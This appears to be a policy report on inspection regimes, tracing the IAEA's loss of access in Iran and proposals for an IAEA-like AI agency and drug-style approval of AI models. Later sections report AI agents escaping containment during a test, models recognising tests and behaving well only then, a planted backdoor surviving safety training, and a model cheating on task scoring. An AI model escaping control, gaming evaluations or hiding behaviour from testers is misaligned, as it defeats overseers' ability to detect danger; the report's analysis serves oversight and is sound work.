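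A rough calculation reproduces the figure. Engineers measure enrichment effort in separative work units. Producing the IAEA's significant quantity, 25 kg of uranium-235 at weapons grade, takes about 5,400 units from natural uranium. Iran was allowed to keep 5,060 old centrifuges running, which would need 14 months at 0.9 units each a year. It was also allowed to keep 300 kg of low-enriched uranium gas, and starting from that would save two or three months.

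The calculation covers only the declared plants, so the agreement also included tools for finding secret ones. Inspectors could monitor uranium from the mills onwards for 25 years, and the production of key centrifuge parts for 20 years. A secret enrichment plant would therefore also need secret supplies of uranium and centrifuge parts. If inspectors had an independent 30% chance of detecting each of three secret activities, they would have a 66% chance of detecting at least one.

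At the declared plants, instruments on the pipes continuously measured how far Iran was enriching its uranium, so inspectors didn't have to wait for laboratory results. Iran also had to buy nuclear-related equipment through an official procurement channel, and the other parties could object to a purchase. Any purchase outside the channel broke the rules, whatever the goods were for.

The agreement set a limit of 24 days for resolving disputes over access to suspected sites. Iran and the IAEA had 14 days to reach a settlement, a commission of the eight parties then had seven days to decide, and Iran had three days to comply. The commission needed only five votes to decide, so Iran, Russia and China could not block an inspection if the others agreed. Critics objected that Iran could remove a lot of equipment in 24 days. Uranium particles would have been harder to remove, and inspectors in Syria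 found some after nine months.

The agreement also reversed the effect of the Security Council veto. If a party complained of serious non-performance, the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council passed a resolution to keep them suspended. Any permanent member could veto that resolution, so Russia and China could not use their own vetoes to protect Iran. This came closer than any earlier nuclear deal to Baruch's 1946 demand that no veto protect violators.

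### Losing access, 2018 to 2025

The IAEA confirmed in January 2016 that Iran had taken the required steps, and President Trump announced the American withdrawal from the agreement in May 2018, according to a timeline from KVIA, an American television station. Until then, the IAEA had reported that Iran was keeping to the main limits. Trump objected that several limits would expire and that the agreement did not cover missiles. Israel had also just published documents about Iran's past nuclear weapons work. Its agents had taken them from a secret archive in Tehran that the new monitoring had not uncovered.

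Iran stayed within the limits for about a year after the withdrawal and then exceeded them in stages. In April 2021 it began enriching uranium to 60%, close to the 90% typical of weapons. It also reduced inspectors' access, as the table shows.

| Period | Declared plants | Centrifuge workshops | Visits to undeclared places |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2016 to February 2021 | Regular access | Access and cameras | Under the Additional Protocol |
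| February 2021 to June 2022 | Regular access | Cameras only, with Iran keeping the recordings | None under the protocol |
| June 2022 to June 2025 | Regular access | None | None under the protocol |
| June 2025 to February 2026 | Bushehr power plant, then many other undamaged plants | None | None |
| Since the war of February 2026 | Bushehr only | None | None |

When Iran removed the monitoring equipment in June 2022, inspectors lost their unbroken record of how many centrifuges it had made. IAEA (2025) reported that it could not restore this record. Inspectors could use new cameras to count future production, but not to find out where the earlier machines had gone.

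The missing record mattered more as Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60% grew. Enriching uranium from 60% to 90% takes about 1% of the work needed to reach 90% from natural uranium. A small hidden plant could therefore produce 90% enriched uranium, which would once have required a large plant, and inspectors no longer knew whether Iran had spare centrifuges to put in one.

Samples from places connected with the archive had shown traces of undeclared uranium. Iran never gave the IAEA a satisfactory explanation. Western officials suspect the traces come from a secret weapons programme that ended in 2003, while Iran says it has never sought a bomb. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's Board found Iran in non-compliance for failing to cooperate.

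### The wars of 2025 and 2026

Iran responded the same day by announcing a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. The IAEA planned to inspect it on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran that day, as Mediafax's *Mister în jurul unei instalații nucleare din Iran* recounts. The United States attacked three nuclear sites on 22 June. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors for their safety. On 2 July Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation with the agency, although its safeguards agreement gives it no right to do so.

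On 9 September 2025 Iran and the IAEA agreed in Cairo on steps to resume inspections. Britain, France and Germany had already triggered the return of UN sanctions, which took effect later that month. As intended, the reversed veto kept Russia and China from blocking the sanctions, but it could not make them comply, and both said the sanctions had no legal force.

By November inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged plants, according to an IAEA statement (2025). On 20 November the IAEA's Board demanded fuller information, and Iran ended the Cairo agreement the same day. In February 2026 the IAEA saw vehicles in satellite images regularly visiting the entrance to tunnels at Isfahan where Iran had stored enriched uranium. The agency asked for access, and Iran refused.

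The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February, killing its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and inspections stopped once more. In June the American and Iranian presidents signed a memorandum to end the fighting. Yamaguchi and Gambrell (2026), in *UN nuclear agency boss says inspectors will visit Iran's nuclear sites*, reported that the memorandum called for Iran to dilute its highly enriched uranium under IAEA supervision. Rafael Grossi, the agency's head, said inspections were therefore "going to happen". A day earlier, an Iranian spokesman had said no visits to the bombed sites were planned.

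The memorandum left the details of the nuclear programme to a final agreement, due within 60 days. The memorandum broke down first over shipping. Iran claimed a right to manage traffic through the Strait of Hormuz and attacked ships on a route outside its control, according to WTOP News' *What remains of the Iran deal as fighting rages* (2026). American strikes resumed on 7 July. Xinhua's *Is the U.S.-Iran memorandum of understanding still alive?* (2026) noted that each government accused the other of breaking the agreement first. The 60 days ran out on 17 August without a final deal, according to The Indian Express' *The Iran-US MoU ends today* (2026), and inspectors never reached the enrichment sites.

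On 9 September 2026 the IAEA's Board voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council. Russia, China and Niger voted against. The Board had postponed this step three times since finding Iran in non-compliance, according to ABP Live's *Iran, The IAEA And The Security Council* (2026), an opinion article. Russia and China can veto any new sanctions. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group called the referral "an exercise in futility" in AFP's *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026).

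### What inspectors can see in December 2026

Iran has declared 22 nuclear facilities. Since the 2026 war began, inspectors have entered only the Bushehr site, where one power reactor operates and two more are planned. They visited in June and September. The agency's report of 13 November said it could not rule out that Iran had diverted declared nuclear material, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*.

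The largest unknown is the enriched uranium. IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) estimates that Iran had 440.9 kg enriched to 60% when the first strikes began, of which inspectors had verified 432.9 kg. That stock contained about 265 kg of uranium-235, enough for about ten bombs after further enrichment, counting one bomb per significant quantity of 25 kg. The IAEA believes that more than 200 kg is still at one site, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*, but it cannot check. The detection goal for such material is one month, but inspectors have not seen it for nearly 18 months.

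The agency also cannot say how many centrifuges Iran has, whether it has stopped enriching, or exactly where the new plant at Isfahan is. Satellites provide some reassurance, and Grossi said in October that there was no sign of Iran repairing its bombed plants. But satellites cannot measure uranium in a tunnel or find a small workshop in an ordinary building.

In mid-November Iran's deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, ruled out visits to the damaged sites until the war had permanently ended and the United States had met Iran's conditions. He said the request for access was probably meant to find out how well American weapons had worked, according to Arab News' *Iran rules out UN inspections of damaged nuclear sites until war ends*. That claim is convenient for Iran, but inspectors at a bombed plant would inevitably learn which parts had survived, and an attacker could use that knowledge.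 The conflict Coe and Vaynman describe between detection and military secrecy is especially severe while the bombing continues.

On 29 November Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, argued that the IAEA could not demand inspections while refusing to condemn the strikes, according to The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026). Grossi, however, had repeatedly said that nobody should attack nuclear facilities. The United States has offered $20 million for information about the nuclear programme, which suggests that it now depends heavily on informants.

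### Did inspection fail in Iran?

On one reading, inspection of Iran's programme worked, and the failure was political. Inspectors measured the declared uranium closely, reported the move to 60% enrichment promptly and found traces at sites that Iran had hidden. They had also confirmed that Iran was keeping to the 2015 limits when the United States abandoned the agreement. As with North Korea, governments had early warning and plenty of evidence but could not agree on how to respond.

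This reading leaves out the sites that inspectors did not find on their own. An opposition group exposed Natanz, Western governments exposed Fordow, and Israeli agents took the archive that led inspectors to several of the later traces. Inspectors were good at testing a suspicion once somebody told them where to look, but they rarely supplied the first lead to a secret plant.

The other reading is that inspection cannot outlast the political bargain that supports it. Iran accepted extra inspection tools in 2015 in exchange for sanctions relief, and stopped allowing them after it lost that relief. Avenhaus's formula for false alarms shows why a state has less reason to comply if it expects to be punished anyway. With a gain from cheating of 10 and a loss of 90 if detected, the chance of detection required to deter cheating rises from 10% to 60% if the state expects to lose 50 even when it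 complies. Iran learned from the American withdrawal that it could comply and still face sanctions, and later governments may expect the same.

But the basic inspections outlasted the bargain. For seven years after the American withdrawal, inspectors kept visiting Natanz and Fordow and measuring uranium that Iran was enriching far beyond the agreed limit. The Non-Proliferation Treaty still required those visits, and Iran still had reasons to avoid an open break. War ended the visits, and Iran has since made the inspectors' return part of a wider negotiation. The tools for finding undeclared plants depended on Iran's continued consent, and inspectors lost them first. By June 2025 inspectors could account for nearly every kilogram of the 60% uranium but could not rule out a hidden plant where Iran might enrich it further.

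## Proposals for an international AI agency, 2023 to 2026

In *Governance of superintelligence* (May 2023), OpenAI leaders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" for superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human level. The IAEA had already lost track of Iran's centrifuge production by then.

The proposed authority would oversee every project above a set level of capability or compute. It could inspect systems, require audits, test whether developers meet safety standards and restrict how widely they release a model. Companies could adopt some of these rules voluntarily at first, and individual countries could then impose them. Developers below the threshold would not need licences or audits.

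Under this proposal, companies would keep doing the most dangerous work, but under inspection. The consultants of 1946 had rejected that arrangement for nuclear plants. Altman and his co-authors also mentioned a joint project set up by governments that many existing efforts would join, which was closer to the 1946 plan. They argued that stopping superintelligence would take something like global surveillance, and that even this might fail. OpenAI had a commercial interest in that conclusion, since inspection would let it keep building.

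On 12 June 2023 António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, backed the idea of an AI watchdog like the IAEA (MalaysiaNow, *UN chief backs idea of global AI watchdog like nuclear agency*, 2023). He added that only member states could create one (Organiser, *UN chief backs proposal of global AI watchdog like nuclear agency*, 2023). In July he told the Security Council that he welcomed calls for a new body inspired by the IAEA, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) or the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) (United Nations). These three bodies do very different work. ICAO sets rules for air travel, while the IPCC assesses research and does not carry out inspections.

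Guterres then appointed an advisory body, whose 2024 report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, recommended a scientific panel and a regular dialogue among governments. The report left open the option of an institution with verification and enforcement powers later, if the risks became more serious.

Altman returned to the idea in February 2026, when he told a summit in New Delhi that the world "may need something like the IAEA", according to Japan Today's *OpenAI's Altman says world 'urgently' needs AI regulation* (2026). In October he told OpenAI's staff about three proposals for developing AI safely, according to The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI*, which relied on unnamed people familiar with the meeting and is summarised in Correio do Estado's *Sam Altman alerta para um possível final "terrível"*. He seemed to favour an inspectorate like the IAEA. Another proposal was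 a joint organisation of the leading laboratories. In the last, which he called "terrible", a single company would get so far ahead that it could stop everyone else.

Huxiu's *Sam Altman内部讨论超级智能治理三条路径 并称OpenAI不能主动失去竞争优势* (2026) reports that Altman also said OpenAI could not give up its competitive edge while waiting for others to agree. A company in that position will accept limits only if it can be confident that its rivals are observing them too.

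### The jobs an agency might do

People who call for an "IAEA for AI" often want different things. *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* (Wasil, 2024) lists IAEA functions that an AI agency could copy, including safety standards, inspections, emergency response and information-sharing. The table adds the climate panel's work and shows what each function would require.

| Job | Older body that does it | What it would need from AI developers |
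|---|---|---|
| Building scientific consensus | IPCC | Little beyond published research and test results |
| Setting standards | ICAO, IAEA | Willingness, or a legal duty, to follow them |
| Reporting incidents | IAEA | Prompt and honest reports of failures |
| Sharing benefits | IAEA, OPCW | Models, computing power or training for other countries |
| Inspecting | IAEA, OPCW | Entry to data centres, and access to records and models |

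A government or company can support an international AI agency but want it to do only less intrusive work, such as coordinating standards. In September 2026 OpenAI asked the United States to lead a coalition to coordinate global AI standards, as Ruberry (2026) reported in *OpenAI calls for global US-led coalition on AI safety*. Such a coalition could operate without inspectors.

Shared benefits could attract countries that have no frontier developers, as the promise of nuclear power and medicine did in the 1950s. Sharing them would also recreate the IAEA's conflict between promoting a technology and policing it. But an AI agency could let a country use a model over the internet without handing over the weights, and could later cut off access, whereas the IAEA could not switch off a reactor.

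### Who would inspect whom

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), by Lewis Ho and colleagues, divides the work among four possible institutions. A commission would assess the science, and a governance organisation would set standards and perhaps monitor compliance. A partnership of governments and companies would spread access to AI, and a joint project would give safety researchers the models and computing power they need. Governments could then start with the commission and add inspection once they agreed on it.

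*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Robert Trager and colleagues, 2023) proposed an organisation that would certify countries instead of companies. Each country would regulate its own developers, and the organisation would check whether the country's rules and regulators met an international standard. Certified countries would refuse to import goods made with AI from uncertified ones, and could also refuse to sell them chips. The proposal borrows from ICAO, which audits national aviation authorities, and from the Financial Action Task Force, which lists countries with weak controls on money laundering.

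Certifying countries would require fewer international inspectors and keep more company secrets within each country, but it would depend heavily on national regulators. Drug regulators can trust each other's inspections because they share an interest in safe medicines, but a government that hoped to gain a military lead from AI would have much less reason to report its own developers. Import bans would also be hard to apply, because customs officers usually cannot tell whether someone used a particular AI model to make a product.

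In September 2024 a group of scientists wanted to begin with national authorities and create an international body in the long term, according to Fortune (2024). Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* describes a body that would first coordinate these authorities, then audit rules across countries, and might eventually make market access depend on compliance.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) stays closer to the nuclear model. It proposes an International AI Agency that would set standards, share benefits and monitor individual companies and data centres. The agency would first compare companies' published safety policies with their conduct, then try out remote checks on computing. Auditors would enter data centres only later, and might examine randomly chosen chips there for tampering.

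Belfield proposes a Secure Chips Agreement to support the agency. Members would sell large quantities of advanced AI chips only to countries that met the agency's standards. Similarly, Article III of the Non-Proliferation Treaty bars members from supplying nuclear material and specialised equipment to states without nuclear weapons unless IAEA safeguards cover the material. Access to chips would give countries a reason to accept inspection, as access to reactors did.

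Chips may give suppliers more leverage than reactors did. According to Belfield, between 6 and 59 manufacturers make each of the items on the nuclear suppliers' control list, while one to three companies dominate many steps in making AI chips. A reactor can run for decades, but AI chips become outdated within a few years. If performance for the same money doubled every two years, a country cut off for four years would pay about four times as much as its competitors for the same computation.

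But a country caught cheating would still have the chips it had already bought, and because a large training run takes only months, it could finish the forbidden model long before the shortage affected it. The threat of losing chip supplies would also do little to deter the United States, whose companies design most of the chips, and would become less effective against any country that learned to make its own.

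Wasil considers a more drastic design, in which governments would ban the most advanced research everywhere except in one international laboratory. Ian Hogarth, who chaired Britain's AI Safety Institute, proposed such an "island", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has supported a similar joint laboratory. Any such research elsewhere would then be a breach whatever its purpose, as a uranium mine outside the control of the authority proposed in 1946 would have been. Inspectors would still have to find secret projects, and companies would have to give up their most valuable work.

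Wasil and colleagues drew on nuclear, chemical, biological and export-control agreements for lessons about AI. Their export-control case was the Wassenaar Arrangement of 1996, whose members agree by consensus on lists of weapons and dual-use goods to control. It has no inspectors, and each government decides how to apply the lists. Russia has obstructed updates since it invaded Ukraine, so other members have had to set controls outside the arrangement, which has no procedure for expelling Russia. A chip treaty that also required consensus could soon be out of date if one member blocked updates.

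Wasil and colleagues also expect technical experts to prefer working for an agency that does more than police others. The consultants of 1946 similarly worried that an agency limited to policing would struggle to recruit inspectors.

### Objections to the nuclear model

Critics point out that governments founded the IAEA after Hiroshima had shown what a nuclear bomb could do, while experts still disagree about how and when AI might cause a catastrophe. Belfield replies that the leading governments already accept that frontier AI could threaten national security, and that tests of new models will provide better evidence. Wasil agrees more with the critics and thinks serious negotiations will require a stronger consensus first.

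The nuclear record suggests that even agreement on the danger of AI would not be enough to create an agency. In 1946 the United States and the Soviet Union both understood the danger of the bomb, yet neither would accept the other's terms for controlling it. Governments would still have to settle what each must give up and who goes first.

Another objection is that AI is software, not a physical material like uranium. In October 2026 Vadim Kozyulin of the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy called an IAEA for AI unlikely because the technology's spread is hard to control, according to Lenta.ru's *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили* (2026). Belfield agrees that a finished model is intangible but says that producing one is a physical process. He estimates that by 2030 the largest training run could need tens of millions of chips and five gigawatts of power, about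 as much as a city of a million people uses. An agency could therefore monitor the training run, much as the IAEA monitors enrichment.

This answers only part of the objection. Physics roughly fixes the amount of plutonium a bomb needs, so the IAEA could use the same 8 kg figure for decades. But the compute needed to train a dangerous model can fall as methods improve. If developers halved the requirement every year, a model that took 10^26 FLOP today would take 1.25 × 10^25 in three years and could fall below an unchanged threshold. Belfield acknowledges that large improvements in algorithms, or training spread across many sites, would make his proposals much less attractive.

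The nuclear powers exempted themselves from mandatory inspection, whereas an AI agency would most need to inspect the United States and China, the countries with the most advanced models. The IAEA's record therefore provides little evidence of whether great powers would accept such inspections.

Belfield acknowledges that critics could attack his chip agreement for dividing countries as unfairly as the Non-Proliferation Treaty does, and that importers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates might resent it. He replies that American export controls already cut some countries off from chips, and that his agreement would give them a way to regain access. Even so, he thinks an agency of American allies without China is more likely than one that includes it. Such an agency could harmonise rules among allies, but it could not reassure the United States and China about each other's projects.

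The chemical weapons treaty is a better precedent here, because it applies the same rules to every member and its inspectors oversaw the destruction of the American and Russian stockpiles. Wasil and colleagues suggest that an agreement between the United States and China alone could also draw on the START missile treaties. A wider agency could reserve seats for the leading AI powers, as the IAEA's Board does for countries with advanced nuclear technology.

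Time is a further problem. The IAEA took 14 years to produce its standard inspection agreement and another 26 to introduce the Additional Protocol. Belfield finds this encouraging because it shows that a weak agency can grow into a strong one. But he also expects a new generation of frontier models every one to two years. At that rate, seven to fourteen generations would appear in 14 years, and an agency that grew as slowly as the IAEA would be writing rules for models no longer in use.

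Finally, critics say the agency cannot force anyone to comply. Mike Watson of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, argued in 2023 that the IAEA model had already failed. Belfield answers that most assessments judge the IAEA a success at developing safeguards and monitoring compliance. Both claims can be partly true, since the IAEA detected Iran's and North Korea's breaches but depended on governments to act on them.

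Wasil and colleagues give the objection more weight. Besides Iran and Syria, they cite the American finding in 2024 that Russian forces had used chemical weapons in Ukraine. Russia lost its seat on the OPCW's Executive Council, but the OPCW opened no official investigation and, by their account, called the evidence "insufficiently substantiated". An AI agency that referred cases to the Security Council would face the same difficulty, because the United States and China both have vetoes.

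Wasil answers that an agreement need not hold forever if it gives researchers 10, 30 or 50 years to learn how to build advanced AI safely. This is a reasonable defence of an imperfect regime, provided the regime detects breaches early. If a country secretly trained a superintelligent model in the fifth year, the remaining years of the agreement would be of little use.

### What exists in December 2026

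The time since OpenAI's proposal is about as long as the time between Eisenhower's 1953 speech and the founding of the IAEA. Since the proposal, governments have created several international bodies on AI, mainly to study, discuss or share the technology.

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly set up a 40-member scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel assesses research on AI's risks and benefits but does not prescribe policy. During a test in July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents escaped containment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The panel called the incident "one of the clearest real-world warnings yet" of how people could lose control of AI, according to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*.

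Ten countries and the European Union agreed in Seoul in 2024 to form a network of national AI institutes, which test models and compare methods. Their access to models can depend on politics. In October 2026, for example, the Trump administration lifted a block on American laboratories giving Britain's institute early access to their models, according to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*.

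China is promoting a separate body, the World AI Cooperation Organization. Twenty-nine states signed its founding agreement in Shanghai in July 2026, and the number later reached 38, according to Klerk.ru's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ*. The organization is meant to help members share technology, coordinate national strategies and run joint research. These tasks resemble the IAEA's work to spread the benefits of nuclear technology, but they don't include inspections like the IAEA's.

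On 9 November several governments and seven companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, backed a call from Paris for independent evaluations and better incident reporting. The French announcement included no timetable or penalties, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are also planning an industry standards body, but Huxiu reports that they disagree about whether the body should test models itself.

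None of these bodies can inspect a laboratory or data centre without its owner's consent. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can demand access to general-purpose models to evaluate them, but only as the regulator of the EU market.

The most specific recent proposal came on 13 October 2026, when about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for an international body on AI systems capable of cyberattacks. According to CNA, the body would set standards for containing such systems and keep a registry, eventually public, of serious security incidents. Developers would at first keep frontier models physically disconnected from outside networks, under independent oversight.

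Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign. He has argued that the recent incidents were mainly engineering failures. But containment standards would help with such failures too, so this proposal requires less agreement about the ultimate danger than OpenAI's 2023 proposal did.

The incident registry would be harder to police than a registry of drug trials, because incidents cannot be registered in advance. If a company concealed an incident, the registry would contain no sign of it, and inspectors or whistleblowers would have to find it.

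On 23 November Guterres asked governments to agree within a year on a framework for managing AI risks, "backed by independent and credible oversight" (The Times of Israel, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, 2026). He is stepping down after a decade in office (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI*, 2026), so his successor will have to pursue the framework. The General Assembly plans an informal meeting on AI on 15 December, and the next Global Dialogue is due in May 2027. Biometric Update reports that governments have not yet decided who would enforce any rules.

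## Proposals for drug-style approval of AI models, 2023 to 2026

An international agency would need the consent of governments, but a national regulator can bar a company from selling a product in its market. In May 2023, OpenAI's leaders called for "something like an IAEA". That same month, Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, asked a Senate subcommittee for an FDA-like safety review of AI "prior to widespread deployment". He also wanted an agency that could recall flawed systems, according to Fox News' *Altman discusses his ‘greatest fears’ for AI at Senate hearing* (2023).

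The next month, in *Replies to Senate Queries*, Marcus (2023) specified that a developer would have to submit a safety case, an argument backed by evidence that its system is safe enough for large-scale use. Outside experts would evaluate it and could demand more data or further safeguards. Small releases for research would need little more than registration. He also asked, in Time's *In the Rush to AI, We Can’t Afford to Trust Big Tech*, for independent scientists to have access before a wide release, as part of an evaluation resembling a clinical trial.

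At the same Senate hearing, Altman proposed an agency that would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could revoke licences. He also proposed that models have to pass specific tests before release, for example of whether they could copy themselves and escape, and that independent auditors check the results.

### Where to put the veto

Marcus's regulator would step in just before wide release. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023), by Merlin Stein and Connor Dunlop, puts the main veto at the same point but would involve the regulator much earlier. Developers would have to notify it of large training runs and share information about them, though it could not veto the training itself. Using the model in a high-risk setting such as a hospital would require a second approval.

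The burden of proof would fall on the developer, as it has on drug companies since 1962. But the Ada Lovelace Institute accepts that there is no agreed standard yet for a safe general-purpose model. It would therefore start with light approval requirements and strong duties of disclosure, then set firmer thresholds as the regulator learned. This order is sensible, but it weakens the regulator's power to refuse approval in the early years. Without a defined standard for developers to meet, officials would have to approve most models or refuse some largely on their own judgement.

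The AI Now Institute thinks approval works best for particular applications of AI. A regulator can ask whether a model sorts hospital patients correctly, much as it asks whether a drug lowers blood pressure. The institute sees "potentially intractable challenges" in approving the underlying model, because nobody can list all the possible harms in advance. It suggests borrowing from financial regulation for underlying models, and does not endorse a new AI agency.

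The institute mainly argues that the FDA produces knowledge as well as safety. Drug companies had little reason to find out whether their medicines worked until they needed the evidence to sell them. The poor results of the 1960s review of older drugs support this. The institute says AI developers likewise offer too little evidence of their products' benefits, and regulators cannot weigh risks against benefits that nobody has measured. However, the makers of general-purpose models seldom make claims specific enough to test. Requiring approval for applications built on a model would also not stop a criminal from using the model itself to break into computers, because the criminal would not apply for approval.

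None of these three proposals includes a clear veto over a new model before a company uses it internally. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, published in August 2026 by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group in Washington, proposes federal standards that would apply to models whether the public or only the developer's staff used them. If examiners and a developer disagreed about whether a safeguard was adequate, further development or deployment would stop until they settled the dispute.

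In an emergency, senior officials could immediately halt training, internal use or release. The order would lapse after 72 hours unless they asked a court to extend it, and the court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. ARI's proposal would therefore put the burden of proof on the government in emergencies, rather than on the developer as in routine disputes.

### The conditions that medicines meet

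*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) examines what makes approval regulation, which combines required tests with a veto, workable for medicines. The regulator can identify the product and the company responsible for it. It has tests that measure the main risks, and it can see when a company is developing a drug and running the tests. The number of companies is manageable, and doctors, hospitals and insurers help enforce the rules.

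The approved product is harder to define in AI than in medicine. A drug remains the same molecule after approval, whereas a developer can keep updating a model, and customers can train it further or connect it to other software. Any of these changes may alter the risks. Requiring approval for every change would give the regulator more applications than it could review, but if no changes needed approval, a developer could get a restricted version approved and loosen the restrictions later.

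The FDA lets makers of medical software agree with it in advance on changes they may make without a new review. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) similarly suggests thresholds for when a new version of a model needs another evaluation. Such rules can work while one company controls the model. Once the weights are public, anyone can modify them without telling the regulator.

The leading companies are easier to identify. ARI would cover only developers that had used at least 10^26 FLOP to train a model and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. It expects only a handful to meet both thresholds, so today's industry seems manageable. But more efficient methods could let many smaller developers reach the same capabilities, and companies could move to countries with weaker rules. AI also has no counterpart to the doctors who decide whether to prescribe an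 approved drug and the insurers who decide whether to pay for it.

Tests of AI are much less mature than tests of drugs. Toxicologists know how to look for liver damage, how likely it is and what it does to patients. No comparable data exist for the ways a model might cause a catastrophe. Developers rely heavily on red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour. Carpenter and Ezell compare this to the stress tests that supervisors give banks. Stress tests before the 2008 financial crisis did not include a large enough fall in house prices, and red teams can likewise miss a danger that nobody has imagined.

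The regulator also has to know that the tests took place. Companies need permission to test drugs on people, and hospitals and outside researchers usually take part. An AI developer can test a model on its own computers, repeat the test quietly and report the best result. Even the FDA struggles to enforce testing after approval. For drugs the FDA approved in 2008, companies had completed only 26 of 85 promised studies five years later, according to a study that Carpenter and Ezell cite.

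Developing the largest models takes so much computing power that it leaves some evidence outsiders can see. But a regulator that acts only at release may act too late. An unapproved drug can be stored without harming anyone, whereas a thief can copy a model's weights and use them elsewhere. A model can also do damage during testing, as OpenAI's agents did when they reached Hugging Face's systems in July 2026. Merrell's distribution of thalidomide exposed the same weakness in the 1938 drug law.

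Carpenter and Ezell consider the greatest obstacles to be enforcing rules on testing and development, and the lack of established indicators of catastrophic risk. They think both may be temporary, since the FDA took most of a century to develop its methods. They also warn against relying on learning by experience when a disaster would be hard to recover from. The Hugging Face incident has since strengthened the case for controls before release, but it does not give regulators better tests.

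### Models that can recognise a test

A drug acts the same way in a clinical trial as it does in a patient at home. Patients and doctors know they are in a trial, so researchers often hide from them who is receiving the drug and who is receiving a placebo. Companies have cheated by substituting samples or inventing data.

Some other products behave differently under test. In 2015 American regulators announced that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to recognise an official emissions test and run cleanly only during the test. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers had found the difference by measuring emissions during ordinary driving. Volkswagen's engineers programmed this behaviour deliberately, but an AI model could learn something similar in training without anyone intending it. Carpenter and Ezell note that training may reward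 a model for behaving well in tests without making it behave well elsewhere.

In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when told that the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. This is good evidence that a hidden habit can survive safety training, but the researchers planted the habit deliberately, so the experiment is only weak evidence about how often one would arise by itself.

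To behave differently during a test, a model also needs some way to recognise it. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues asked several models to distinguish records of tests from records of real use. Given one of each, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test record as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people and 50% for guessing. A model that recognises a test won't necessarily change its behaviour.

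An approval test is less likely to reveal dangerous behaviour if the model recognises that it is being tested and behaves well as a result. If a model does something dangerous once in every 1,000 ordinary uses, testers who try it 3,000 times should expect three incidents and have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. If the model recognises 90% of the tests and behaves well in those, the testers should expect only 0.3 incidents, and their chance of seeing any falls to 26%. They would need 30,000 attempts to get back to 95%. If the model recognised every test, no number of attempts would be enough. In a drug trial, by contrast, adding patients reliably makes a rare side effect easier to find.

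Models can also cheat by exploiting the way testers score a task. In June 2026 METR, an AI evaluation organisation, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task it has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR did not consider the figures robust, and it had already warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

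If a regulator required extra safeguards for any model with a time horizon above 40 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would fall well below the limit under a rule that counts cheating as failure and far above it under one that counts cheating as success. Counting a cheating attempt as a success exaggerates the model's skill, because the model has not done the task. But it might have been able to do the task honestly, so counting the attempt as a failure may hide a dangerous ability. A developer seeking approval would prefer to count cheating as failure, since that gives the lower figure.

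Drug regulators make companies name a trial's main outcome before it begins, so that they can't pick a favorable one after seeing the results. An AI regulator could likewise fix its scoring rules before testing and require a full record of every attempt. It would still have to deal with forms of cheating that nobody foresaw when writing the rules.

Testers can also make their tests look more like ordinary use, or study a model's internal workings for signs that it is hiding something. The Ada Lovelace Institute suggests releasing a model to a small group, such as vetted researchers, until the developer can show that it is safe to release to everyone. This would produce evidence from real use, as road tests of cars do. It would help less with a model that behaves well until it has access to something valuable, or one that has already caused harm inside the company.

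### Delay, small companies and capture

Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson, writing from a libertarian position, called an "FDA for algorithms" a recipe for technological stagnation that could make the United States lose its lead in computing. The argument over drug lag gives this some support. Delaying a slightly better chatbot usually does less harm than delaying a life-saving drug, but the harm could be great if the model would have sped up medical research or helped to defend computer networks.

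OpenAI proposes a deadline to limit delay. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the U.S. Commerce Department, would evaluate the most capable models before public release, and if CAISI missed the deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. The 1938 drug law had a similar default, but OpenAI's version is weaker because CAISI could not block a model even if it finished the evaluation on time. CAISI could only recommend safeguards, and the developer would have to publish the findings and its response.

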